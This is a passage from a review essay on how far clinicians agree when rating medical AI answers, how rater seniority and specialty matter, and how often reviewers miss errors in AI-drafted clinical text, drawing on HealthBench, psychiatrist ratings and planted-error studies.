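| Physicians differ on the particular case, or would change their own minds | 52% |

The two 8% figures are the least certain, because Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that their model does not fully separate physicians from criteria. Disagreement over particular cases is still the largest part of the variance, but it is about half rather than four fifths. Physicians also account for more than 2.4% of the variance, because they differ in how they apply particular criteria.

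The ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another evaluation, MedHELM, is similar to HealthBench's 0.38, which is the right figure to compare it with because both measure how much clinicians agree. Borgohain and Mariathas instead compare the 0.43 with the 2.4%, which measures how much clinicians differ in leniency, and suggest that yes-or-no judgments may hide variance that a longer scale would reveal.

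No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the last row is occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas think it could be substantial. They cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies they had classed as atypical, a borderline category, and agreed with their earlier reading only 53% of the time.

### Missing information and vague answers

Borgohain and Mariathas also asked which cases cause disputes. In part of HealthBench, physicians working as a group had separately labelled each conversation by its type of uncertainty. Some conversations were ambiguously worded or lacked information that the user could have supplied. Others had all the relevant facts, but medicine has no clear answer. A third set had neither problem.

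| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no clear answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55 (confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). True medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01).

The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not deciding how to treat a patient. Two doctors who would choose different treatments for a condition can easily agree that an answer should say the evidence is mixed, and that this one does. But if the user hasn't given their age or said what medicines they take, each doctor has to imagine the patient, and one who pictures a healthy 30-year-old may accept advice that another, picturing a frail 80-year-old, would reject.

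The comparison's only predictor is the type of uncertainty, so it doesn't hold the criterion constant, and whether an AI asked for enough information may just be harder to judge. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Supplying the missing facts would probably prevent some disputes, but most would remain. When Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict the rest, a model that used the length and wording of the texts did slightly better than guessing, and one that used a numerical representation of their meaning did no better.

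Vague answers, like vague questions, can make raters disagree. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test of medical AI, had two groups of physicians judge the same answers from 11 models against about 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly more senior. Across 82,500 pairs of decisions, the groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met, so they were about equally lenient. The study measured agreement by averaging agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met", each calculated with the single-category formula in the previous section. This average ranged from 0.71 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2's.

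The lower figures came mainly from a minority of cases with very poor agreement. In many of these, the answer was broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who shouldn't take a drug. A generous reader infers the missing point and marks the criterion as met, while a literal reader doesn't. However, different members of each group judged different models, so some of the difference between models may be due to the raters.

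### The same raters on different criteria

A few studies test the effect of the criterion more cleanly, because the same people judged the same material in more than one way. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge AI answers to 200 exam-style questions, with a reference answer on the screen. They had no calibration session and didn't discuss their ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for whether an answer was correct, but only 0.21 for whether the question was easy, medium or hard. The physicians could use the reference answer to judge correctness, but they weren't told whom a hard question should be hard for.

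The physicians could also decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Without that option, they would have had to guess, and the resulting disagreements would have looked like differences of opinion.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports an equally wide range of agreement. Four raters scored AI models' replies to users whose delusions were getting worse. The single-rater ICC was 0.82 for how far the model had recognised the problem, but 0.37 for emotional support. Even on recognition, one rater consistently scored higher than the other three. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between that rater and the others, and at least 0.91 among the others. In the Chinese medicine study by Xie and colleagues, the specialists agreed most on the Western diagnosis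 and least on how to take the medicine.

Raters in these studies agreed more when they could compare the answer with something definite, such as a reference answer or a recognisable statement in the text, than when they had to imagine the answer's effect on someone. HealthBench provides only weak support for extending this to the wording of criteria. Disagreement was slightly higher for criteria that called for a value judgment, but the wording of the criteria and the length of the answer together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. The test covered just 34 criteria, about 70% of which called for value judgments, so it offered little variation in wording to test.

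### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much larger differences between raters. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists, who didn't know which model had written each answer, rated all 360 answers from one to five on eight factors. They had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences.

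The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging their ratings raised the ICCs to 0.223 and 0.556.

The psychiatrists' average scores show that they were not simply strict or lenient:

| Factor | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
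| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| All eight factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

Psychiatrist C gave the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy but the highest for both kinds of harm. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high harm score means more harm or less. The rubric, whose wording the psychiatrists had on screen, defines five as no foreseeable harm. In the results, however, Jafari and colleagues treat higher scores as more harm, and they conclude that C saw the answers as both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. If C followed the rubric, C thought the answers unusually safe but poor in other ways, which would undermine one of the paper's main examples of a coherent clinical outlook.

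After the rating, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and was fairly forgiving of an answer that avoided it. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought a cold but safe answer could drive them away. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually has no information about. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different but legitimate clinical philosophies, and that more calibration would not have resolved this.

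The interviews make this plausible, but the psychiatrists were asked to explain why their scores differed only after they had given them, so they may have found principles to fit choices they had already made. A's high scores could reflect a philosophy of putting safety first or just a general tendency to score generously. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how stable their views were.

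Part of the low agreement probably comes from the answers themselves. Most of the average scores are near four, which suggests that the answers didn't differ much in quality, and that alone would lower the ICC. On a typical answer and factor, the psychiatrists' scores were about half a point from their shared average, a much smaller disagreement than an ICC of 0.2 might suggest.

Jafari and colleagues' figures show the most disagreement on answers about hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points, slightly above the 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, although they report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. It was lowest on ADHD, at 0.461. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant, but at 0.14 points it was much smaller than the 1.69-point difference between A and C on boundaries.

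### The "boundaries" factor

The clearest and most easily traced disagreement in the study is on boundaries. Rater C gave a two to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), including 163 of the 170 that rater A gave a four.

Alpha for this factor was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance, with some raters scoring high where others scored low. But a steady gap in leniency can also make alpha negative, even when raters rank texts in the same order, as the previous section showed. That explanation is likelier here because C's average was far below those of the other two raters. C also gave nearly all the answers the same score, and so could hardly have ranked them in the opposite order.

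In the interview, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, which few answers did. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't present itself as therapy.

The rubric gave both A and C grounds for their scores. The description of a two begins with "No disclaimer" and then describes an answer that strays into diagnosis or treatment plans. A four requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. An answer that never mentions being from an AI, doesn't diagnose anything and advises the user to see a doctor fits the first half of the description of a two and the second half of the description of a four, and A and C each scored it on a different half.

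Some of this disagreement comes from a badly built criterion, which combines at least two questions in one score, though Jafari and colleagues call it an irreducible conflict of values. If the psychiatrists had scored separately whether the answer included a statement that it came from an AI, they would probably have agreed almost every time, because they would only have had to read the text. They might still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters. That is a real difference in values, but a much narrower one than an ICC of 0.087 suggests.

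C's scores are also the study's best evidence against carelessness. C gave the same score to 92% of answers, as C's stated rule predicts, and a tired or distracted rater would not do that by accident. For the other seven factors, Jafari and colleagues report no rule that predicts the scores so closely.

### Why raters matter so much more in one study

HealthBench seems to show that the choice of physician rater hardly matters, while the psychiatrist study seems to show that it matters a great deal. Much of this conflict comes from how the studies were set up.

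HealthBench physicians made yes-or-no decisions on criteria that other physicians had already agreed were important. On such questions, a strict physician and a lenient one give different answers only when a case falls between their two thresholds. On a five-point scale they can differ on nearly every answer, especially if each point's description combines several things, as happened for boundaries. Yes-or-no questions do not guarantee agreement, however. In Afrasyab's study of cut-off messages, one of the two clinicians making a yes-or-no decision was much more lenient than the other.

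C had a large effect on the result because the panel had only three members. Without C, the gap in average boundaries scores would have been 0.28 points instead of 1.69. Among 186 physicians, one with C's view of disclaimers would barely affect the result. Three raters can show that this kind of disagreement exists, but not how common it is among psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues also deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical outlooks and patients, which makes disagreement more likely.

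The 2.4% in HealthBench is for a physician's leniency averaged over all criteria, which can hide large differences on individual criteria. B and C differ by only 0.12 points on average across all eight factors, but C is 1.41 points lower on boundaries and 0.82 points higher on likelihood of harm. They would seem nearly interchangeable from their overall averages alone. This is why the HealthBench analysis needed a term for physicians who are strict about different criteria, and why adding it made physicians look more important.

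### When the standard itself varies

Some disagreements come from the standard of care, meaning what competent clinicians in a given setting are expected to do, more than from the rater or the text. Dlugos and colleagues describe a European study of treatment for an enlarged prostate. Herbal remedies made up between 0% and 40% of prescriptions, depending on the country, although the condition was about equally common in each country and the guidelines were similar. Raters from two of these countries could disagree about an AI answer that recommended a herbal remedy, even if each was consistent, careful and typical of their colleagues.

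A published guideline can settle some of these disputes. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers test medical AI, compares the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a companion to HealthBench, with clinical guidelines. An AI model did most of the matching, and people checked its work. The study set aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting. It found that guidelines supported 881 of the other 985, didn't cover 67, contradicted 28, and noted a lack of consensus or evidence for 9.

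By this count, less than 1% of clinical criteria concern a question that the guidelines describe as open. That probably understates how often medical questions are unsettled, since people writing a test prefer questions that have an answer. The 28 criteria that the guidelines contradict create a different problem. Raters who apply one of them faithfully will agree with one another but be wrong by the guideline, and a rater who follows the guideline will look unreliable.

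### Error or principle

Researchers who regard disagreement as error have good evidence. One rater in the study by Reis and colleagues changed their standard for dangerous medicine instructions between two readings, which a difference in clinical philosophy can't explain. Many questions about medical text also have a correct answer, such as whether a dose matches the chart, and a doctor who disagrees without having opened the chart is missing information rather than offering another valid view. Kahneman and colleagues would add that variation is unfair even when nobody can say who is right, because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which doctor was on duty.

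The opposing view has become influential among researchers who study how people label data for AI. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that researchers should preserve genuine differences in judgment, which it separates from errors made for invalid reasons such as sloppiness or misread instructions. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those. The datasets aren't medical, however, and people comparing general chatbot answers are often expressing personal taste. In mental health, B told the interviewers, "There's no blood test for a good response," and the psychiatrists' position is closer to the opposing view.

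The argument that C scored on principle is weakest where it relies on C's consistency. That consistency shows that the low scores weren't accidents, but a rater can be sincere, consistent and wrong, like a doctor who never thinks to check kidney function. Jafari and colleagues are right that discussion may produce a false consensus, in which the less confident person gives way. They have less basis for claiming that discussion couldn't have helped, since they tried only one 90-minute session, with a rubric that was ambiguous on the point where the psychiatrists differed most.

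*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical method for judging whether a set of labels behaves as if there were one shared truth or several individual ones, but a systematic mistake and a considered principle can produce the same pattern of labels. Asking the rater again gives more direct evidence. If the score changes on a second reading without new information, it was at least partly occasion noise. If it changes once the rater sees the chart or the guideline, the rater had made a mistake or lacked information. A disagreement that remains after both checks, and that follows from a rule the rater can state, may well reflect a principle.

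By that test, much disagreement about the facts in notes, summaries and drug advice is likely to be error, which someone can resolve by looking up the answer. Disagreement about how warm a chatbot should be, or how much it should say about its own limits, is more often about principle. Disagreement on the boundaries factor was of both kinds. Better wording could have separated the questions that A and C were answering, but someone would still have had to decide whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. Averaging their scores avoids that decision. A four and a two average to three, but neither psychiatrist had seen the kind of answer that a three describes in this rubric, one with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive.

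## Whether experience and specialty make a better rater

When two raters disagree, organisers could use the more experienced rater's score instead of averaging the two. This makes sense if experienced raters catch more real errors. Most studies instead measure whether experienced raters agree more with one another or give lower scores. Neither measures how well they catch errors, because senior doctors can agree closely, score harshly and still miss the same wrong dose.

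None of the studies below that compare ratings of AI text by seniority or profession had an independent list of errors, so they can measure how much raters agree and how strict they are, but not how many errors they miss. The best evidence on catching errors comes from a different task, in which doctors read medical images alongside AI suggestions that the researchers knew to be wrong.

### Whether senior raters agree more

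In *CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 30 senior clinicians rated six care plans for one patient with type 2 diabetes without knowing the source of each plan. The researchers' own AI system wrote one plan, general chatbots wrote three, and doctors wrote two. The ICC for a single clinician's ratings ranged from 0.045 for the diagnosis to 0.771 for treatment with Western medicine.

Part of this gap comes from the plans themselves. Average diagnosis scores ranged only from 3.70 to 4.33, compared with 1.37 to 4.07 for treatment, so the clinicians had few real differences in diagnosis to agree about. Some clinicians also scored more leniently than others, and the published standard deviations and confidence intervals imply that this accounted for roughly 60% of the variance in diagnosis scores but only about 3% in treatment scores. All 30 clinicians held senior titles and 28 had more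 than ten years of experience, yet they had no shared standard for scoring a diagnosis. Since no junior clinicians rated the plans, the study can't show whether seniors agree more than juniors do.

Even the close agreement on treatment is hard to interpret. Two clinicians later checked the chatbots' treatment advice in eight areas of care, such as thyroid problems and drug safety. Doubao's plan adequately covered five areas, and GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's covered none. Yet the 30 seniors had given Doubao the lowest treatment score. The three chatbots' scores were close together, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask the seniors for their reasons, so it is unclear whether the seniors spotted a serious problem in Doubao's plan or overlooked its strengths.

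*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared two junior laboratory physicians, with five years' experience, and two senior ones, with more than ten years', as raters of AI interpretations of 100 blood counts. For Grok 4's answers, the ICC for the mean of the two seniors' ratings was 0.782 on accuracy and 0.825 on safety, while the juniors' ICC was below 0.75 on all six qualities they scored. This suggests that seniors agree with each other more, but each group had only two people, so a different pair of juniors might have reversed the result. All four had also practised on 20 reports until they reached a kappa of at least 0.7, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

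Medical students are a cheaper source of ratings. *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) had 26 of them judge 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay. Three students rated each answer, and a physician reviewed each student's first five ratings and corrected misunderstandings of the rubric. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.35 on whether the AI had answered the question, 0.22 on its use of the patient's record and 0.16 on its use of general medical knowledge.

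The three students rarely agreed that an answer contradicted the record. They marked this error 615 times, but two or more of them marked it in only 101 answers. Between 413 and 514 answers therefore received at least one such mark, and more than three quarters of these were marked by only one of the three students. In each of those cases, either the lone student raised a false alarm or the other two missed a contradiction. Soni and Demner-Fushman warn that practising clinicians might have judged the answers differently, but they had no panel of clinicians rate the same answers, so it is unknown which students were right.

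### Whether senior raters are stricter

Studies don't consistently find that senior doctors rate AI answers more harshly than junior doctors do. In *Assessing Generative Pretrained Transformers (GPT) in Clinical Decision-Making* (2024), senior doctors gave higher scores than residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty. Seniors gave GPT-4's answers an average of 4.7 for accuracy and 4.6 for benefit, while residents gave 4.3 and 4.0. Seniors also scored GPT-3.5 higher than residents did on every criterion.

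In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found a slight difference in the other direction. Four second-year radiology residents gave two models' answers an average of 4.15, and three residents in their third to fifth years gave them 4.08, a difference that could easily be chance. The second-year residents were significantly more lenient towards one of the models, ChatGPT-o1, but only by 0.18 points. All seven could consult reference answers, which may have narrowed the gap, and the more senior residents were also still in training.

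Specialists and residents also gave similar scores in *How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?* (Dietrich, De Pellegrin and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-four board-certified hand surgeons and 18 residents rated ChatGPT-4o's advice on three cases for which surgeons accept more than one treatment. The study was too small to reliably detect gaps of less than about one point on the five-point scale, so it can't rule out a difference large enough to matter. Individual raters differed from one another far more than the groups did, with single-rater ICCs between 0.11 and 0.25. In the much larger ClinConsensus test, a panel of mostly residents and a more senior panel were also about equally lenient.

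Comparisons between professions are rarer. In *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets* (Hata, Oami and colleagues, 2026), ten people scored nine leaflets for patients and families about the lasting effects of intensive care. Physicians scored the leaflets slightly lower than lay raters did, and Hata and colleagues suggest this may be because professionals apply stricter standards. However, only two of the raters were lay people, so one generous rater could have produced the difference. Two raters had helped write the clinical guideline on the condition, and their scores did not clearly differ from the others'.

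Lower scores from physicians don't show that they noticed more errors in the leaflets. Two emergency physicians had already screened out the weaker leaflets and found no critical errors that could have caused harm. A low score may mean that the rater saw a mistake, disliked the style, or rarely gives high scores. A senior doctor may score generously because they missed an error or because experience has taught them that an omitted detail doesn't matter.

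### Whether specialists judge their own field better

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether HealthBench physicians disagreed less when judging cases within their own specialty, and found no effect (p = 0.40). The data didn't include the physicians' specialties, so the researchers used an AI model to assign each conversation to a specialty, and treated the specialty each physician had judged most often as that physician's own. A cardiologist who received more family medicine questions than any other kind would therefore count as a family doctor. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases were in the specialty assigned to them.

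Errors like this make any real difference between specialists and non-specialists harder to detect, and Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that the test could have missed one. The test also measured only disagreement. Cardiologists might find errors in heart cases that other doctors miss, yet disagree with one another as often as other doctors do.

Most research panels can't be used to study whether experience and specialty make a better rater. Of the 71 rating studies reviewed by Yang and colleagues, only five used all-clinician panels with more than one specialty. A mixed panel does little good if its surgeons rate empathy and its patients rate drug doses, so the review recommends matching raters to the quality they score.

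### Whether experience protects against wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on experience and AI error, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

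| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience helped when it was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions that the figures don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so some of the drop in accuracy may be because the 12 images were harder.

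A newer study includes that missing comparison. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden. The participants diagnosed each one alone and then saw the photographs again with invented AI suggestions, three of which were wrong. These are the results for those three photographs:

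| Clinical experience | Correct alone | Correct with wrong AI advice | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced doctors were the most accurate when given wrong advice mainly because they had been the most accurate without it. Their accuracy fell by as many points as any other group's. Hedman and colleagues correctly conclude that wrong suggestions misled less experienced doctors more often, but the difference is smaller than that suggests. Their figures imply that when a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the most experienced doctors abandoned the right answer about 47% of the time and the least experienced about 55%. With only three photographs and 34 doctors in the most experienced group, that gap could be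 due to chance.

Specialists resisted wrong advice better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without commercial AI software. Where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, three residents were certain that nothing was there in 19 of 30 ratings without the software and in 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for three board-certified radiologists and stayed at 19 for three neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain.

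This is encouraging evidence for specialists, but it comes from only three people. Specialty also can't be separated from seniority here, because the neuroradiologists had 8 to 18 years' experience in radiology and the other certified radiologists had 5 to 6.5. The software hurt the residents' performance most when it was wrong, but it also helped them most, since they found 69% of the real aneurysms by themselves and all of them with it.

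Experienced doctors also miss things when no AI is misleading them. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency medicine specialists' results on subtle cases of collapsed lung improved by 42.6 percentage points with AI help, so they must have been missing many of these cases without it.

All these doctors were diagnosing from an image in front of them. A clinician signing off a discharge summary is similarly tempted to accept the AI's output, but may have to open another document to find the error. Experience helps a doctor spot a faint shadow on an X-ray, but it may help less with a plausible sentence about metformin, which looks the same whether or not the hospital has stopped the drug.

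### Four kinds of experience

Researchers usually group raters by job title or years since qualifying, but these can be poor guides to what a rater knows. In the study by Dietrich and colleagues, the certified hand surgeons had 0 to 34 years of professional experience and the residents had 0 to 8, so some residents had worked longer than some specialists.

The metformin summary shows why the kind of experience matters. Over years in practice, a doctor learns which omissions tend to cause trouble after discharge. A kidney specialist knows that metformin is risky when the kidneys are failing. Someone who knows local conditions will notice if the summary sends the patient to a clinic that has closed. Similarly, a clinician in Rwanda will notice advice to order a test that the district hospital can't perform. A practised rater may have learned to open the medication chart before scoring. A professor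 of surgery could have 30 years in practice but lack the specialty knowledge, local knowledge and rating practice needed here, and a second-year ward pharmacist might be the only rater to catch the error.

Practice at rating is the easiest of these to supply, but researchers have studied it least on its own. Ye and colleagues trained both their junior and senior raters, and Soni and Demner-Fushman trained all their students, so neither study isolates the effect of training. A useful study would compare trained juniors with untrained seniors on the same texts. If the juniors caught as many errors, hospitals could save their scarcest clinicians for the cases that need them.

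### The case for giving senior raters more weight

The argument for giving senior clinicians' ratings more weight is that they know more medicine and so should recognise more errors, while a plain average wastes that knowledge by counting everyone equally. The image studies offer some support, since the most experienced readers were the most accurate when the AI was wrong.

Giving senior doctors' ratings more weight would be justified only if seniors caught more errors than juniors in AI text, not only on images. They would also have to be better at judging the particular quality being scored, because a doctor who is good at spotting wrong doses may be no better than a patient at judging whether a leaflet is clear. Finally, the gap between seniors and juniors would have to be large compared with the differences among seniors. If one senior catches 90% of errors and another 40%, seniority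 is a poor guide to a rater's reliability.

A suitable experiment would give raters of different seniority the same texts, some with known errors and some without. Researchers would count both missed errors and false alarms, because a rater could avoid missing errors by objecting to everything. If seniors caught 70% of errors and juniors 60%, each group would need to make about 350 judgments of texts with errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Eighteen raters per group, each judging 20 such texts, would just reach that number, but the study would need more judgments because those by the same rater, or of the same text, are not independent.

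Weighting raters by seniority without such evidence can make a panel worse. In the earlier example, only the pharmacist spotted a dangerous dose. Counting a senior physician's score double would raise the mean from about 4.4 to 4.5 and reduce the pharmacist's influence further. An organiser can avoid this by testing each rater on known errors and basing the weights on the results.

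## Which errors reviewers miss, in evaluations and at sign-off

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of real errors the reviewer fails to catch. Researchers can measure it by planting known errors in a text or by having other people recheck the text. In the studies below, the miss rate ranges from about one error in eight to four in five, depending largely on the type of error.

### From the miss rate to errors in the record

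If each draft contains at most one error, then

errors that get through = drafts × error rate × miss rate

Suppose a hospital's AI writes 10,000 drafts a year, 5% of them contain an error that matters, and clinicians catch 35% of these errors at sign-off. Clinicians would correct 175 of the 500 faulty drafts and sign the other 325 with the error still in them.

The hospital could add a second reviewer. If this person also misses 65% of errors, independently of the first, about 211 of the 325 errors the first reviewer missed still get through (325 × 0.65). The real number would probably be higher because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the 500 errors are easy, with a miss rate of 40%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 90%. Each reviewer still misses 65% overall, but together they miss 40 easy errors (250 × 0.4²) and about 203 hard ones (250 × 0.9²), or 243 in all. If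 both reviewers miss the same errors, like the two doctors who never opened the metformin patient's chart, all 325 remain.

A better AI can also bring a smaller benefit than the hospital expects, because clinicians who seldom find a mistake may start to skim. If a new model halves the error rate to 2.5% and clinicians stay as careful as before, about 163 errors get through. If their miss rate rises to 80%, 200 errors get through, and the hospital loses nearly a quarter of the expected improvement.

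In this example the total still falls, because the clinicians were already missing so much. Even if they stopped reading altogether, only 250 errors would get through. The total can rise at hospitals with more careful reviewers. If clinicians start with a miss rate of 20%, 100 of the original 500 errors get through. If their miss rate rises to 50% because the new model is more reliable, 125 of its 250 errors get through, so the better AI leaves more errors in the record.

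The model leaves out mistakes that reviewers add. If they introduced a new error into 1% of drafts, that would be another 100 a year. Its result also depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found at least one error in 67 of 100 summaries by GPT-4, which is now an old model, but only three of the errors in the study scored as potentially causing permanent harm or worse. In a later pilot at Stanford with Gemini 2.5 Pro, physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and judged that 88% had no potential for harm, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. An error rate of 5% is therefore plausible for errors that matter but much too low for errors of any kind.

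### Errors that raters miss in evaluations

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested how many errors raters miss when they read chatbot answers before release. They collected 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, including 140 from a chatbot they had told to insert a factual error. Eight medical experts, six students in medical training and six AI researchers marked any section (roughly a paragraph or list item) that was factually wrong or gave a false impression of certainty, risk or urgency.

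The raters agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.15. Of 1,741 sections that made a claim and had at least two raters, the raters unanimously marked only six as wrong.

Cecil and Freedman then looked for errors that the raters might have missed. They had GPT-5 read the same sections and picked out 834 for adjudication, nearly all because the raters disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. General practitioners hired for the purpose judged all 834 from their own knowledge, and fact-checkers separately judged them by searching for published evidence. The practitioners found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

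An individual first rater caught 21% of the errors according to the practitioners' decisions and 20% according to the fact-checkers', so raters missed about 80%. If three raters missed errors independently at this rate, all three would overlook about half of them. Raters were usually right when they did mark an error. The practitioners confirmed 87% of the marked errors, and the fact-checkers confirmed 75%.

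The medical experts caught the fewest errors, 12% by the practitioners' decisions, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The groups read different sections, so these rates are not directly comparable. Students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the experts could rely on what they knew. Cecil and Freedman suggest that this difference may explain the gap, which would mean that looking things up mattered more than medical training.

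Many of the missed errors were important. In 35% of their initial judgments, made before seeing anyone else's comments, the practitioners found a major error, meaning one that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. They found a minor error in another 30%.

The 80% probably overstates how much the raters overlooked. Their instructions did not ask them to verify references or mark missing information, but some adjudicators counted both as errors. The practitioners also saw comments from the first raters and GPT-5. Those who had found no error, or felt unsure, then had to judge the section again, assuming the comments were correct. About 20% of all the practitioners' judgments changed to "error" at this step, so persuasive but mistaken comments could have led them to mark errors that weren't there. The adjudicators also sometimes disagreed with each other. Pairs of practitioners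 judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

Nobody rechecked the sections that both the raters and GPT-5 had passed, except for 35 where the chatbot had probably inserted an error. Any errors in the unchecked sections would make the true miss rate higher than the measured one.

The raters had also scored each answer as a whole for accuracy, from one to three. These scores correlated only weakly with the share of sections that had errors (−0.39). Most of the longer answers with a perfect average score contained at least one faulty section, and in several, more than half the sections were faulty. An answer can seem accurate overall even when one of its ten paragraphs is dangerous, which is a serious problem for rating studies because most of them collect only overall scores.

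Missed errors also distort later tests that use the ratings as a reference standard. When Cecil and Freedman compared GPT-5's findings with the sections on which all the first raters agreed, only 2% of the errors it reported seemed to be real. When they added the practitioners' decisions, 90% did. GPT-5 had helped to choose which sections the practitioners saw, which biases the 90% figure in its favour, but a developer relying on the raters alone would have rejected a useful tool.

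Experts also missed errors when they reviewed MedExpert, an older set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the experts had passed, and practitioners found errors in 51 of them. Some of the errors were trivial or outside what the MedExpert team had meant to mark, such as a remark about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. Others could have hurt someone, including a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after the test.

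### Four planted errors in replies to patients

A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, gives little reason to assume that clinicians are more careful at sign-off than raters are, even though clinicians know their patient will receive the text. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, editing them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

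One draft misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not identify the signs of a possible blood clot. The last described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as stomach flu.

Each of the four errors got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to Epocrates. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of physicians (seven to nine) sent each faulty draft unedited. By subtraction, another four to eight edited each draft but still sent the error.

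Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. They received no feedback on what they had missed, so nothing in the exercise would have lowered their confidence.

With only 20 physicians, the estimates are rough. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 43% to 82%. The simulation may have made physicians less careful because no patient was at risk, but it may also have made them more alert because 22% of the drafts had a serious error. The study also had no group replying without AI, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the blood clot on their own.

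### Additions and abbreviations in a children's emergency department

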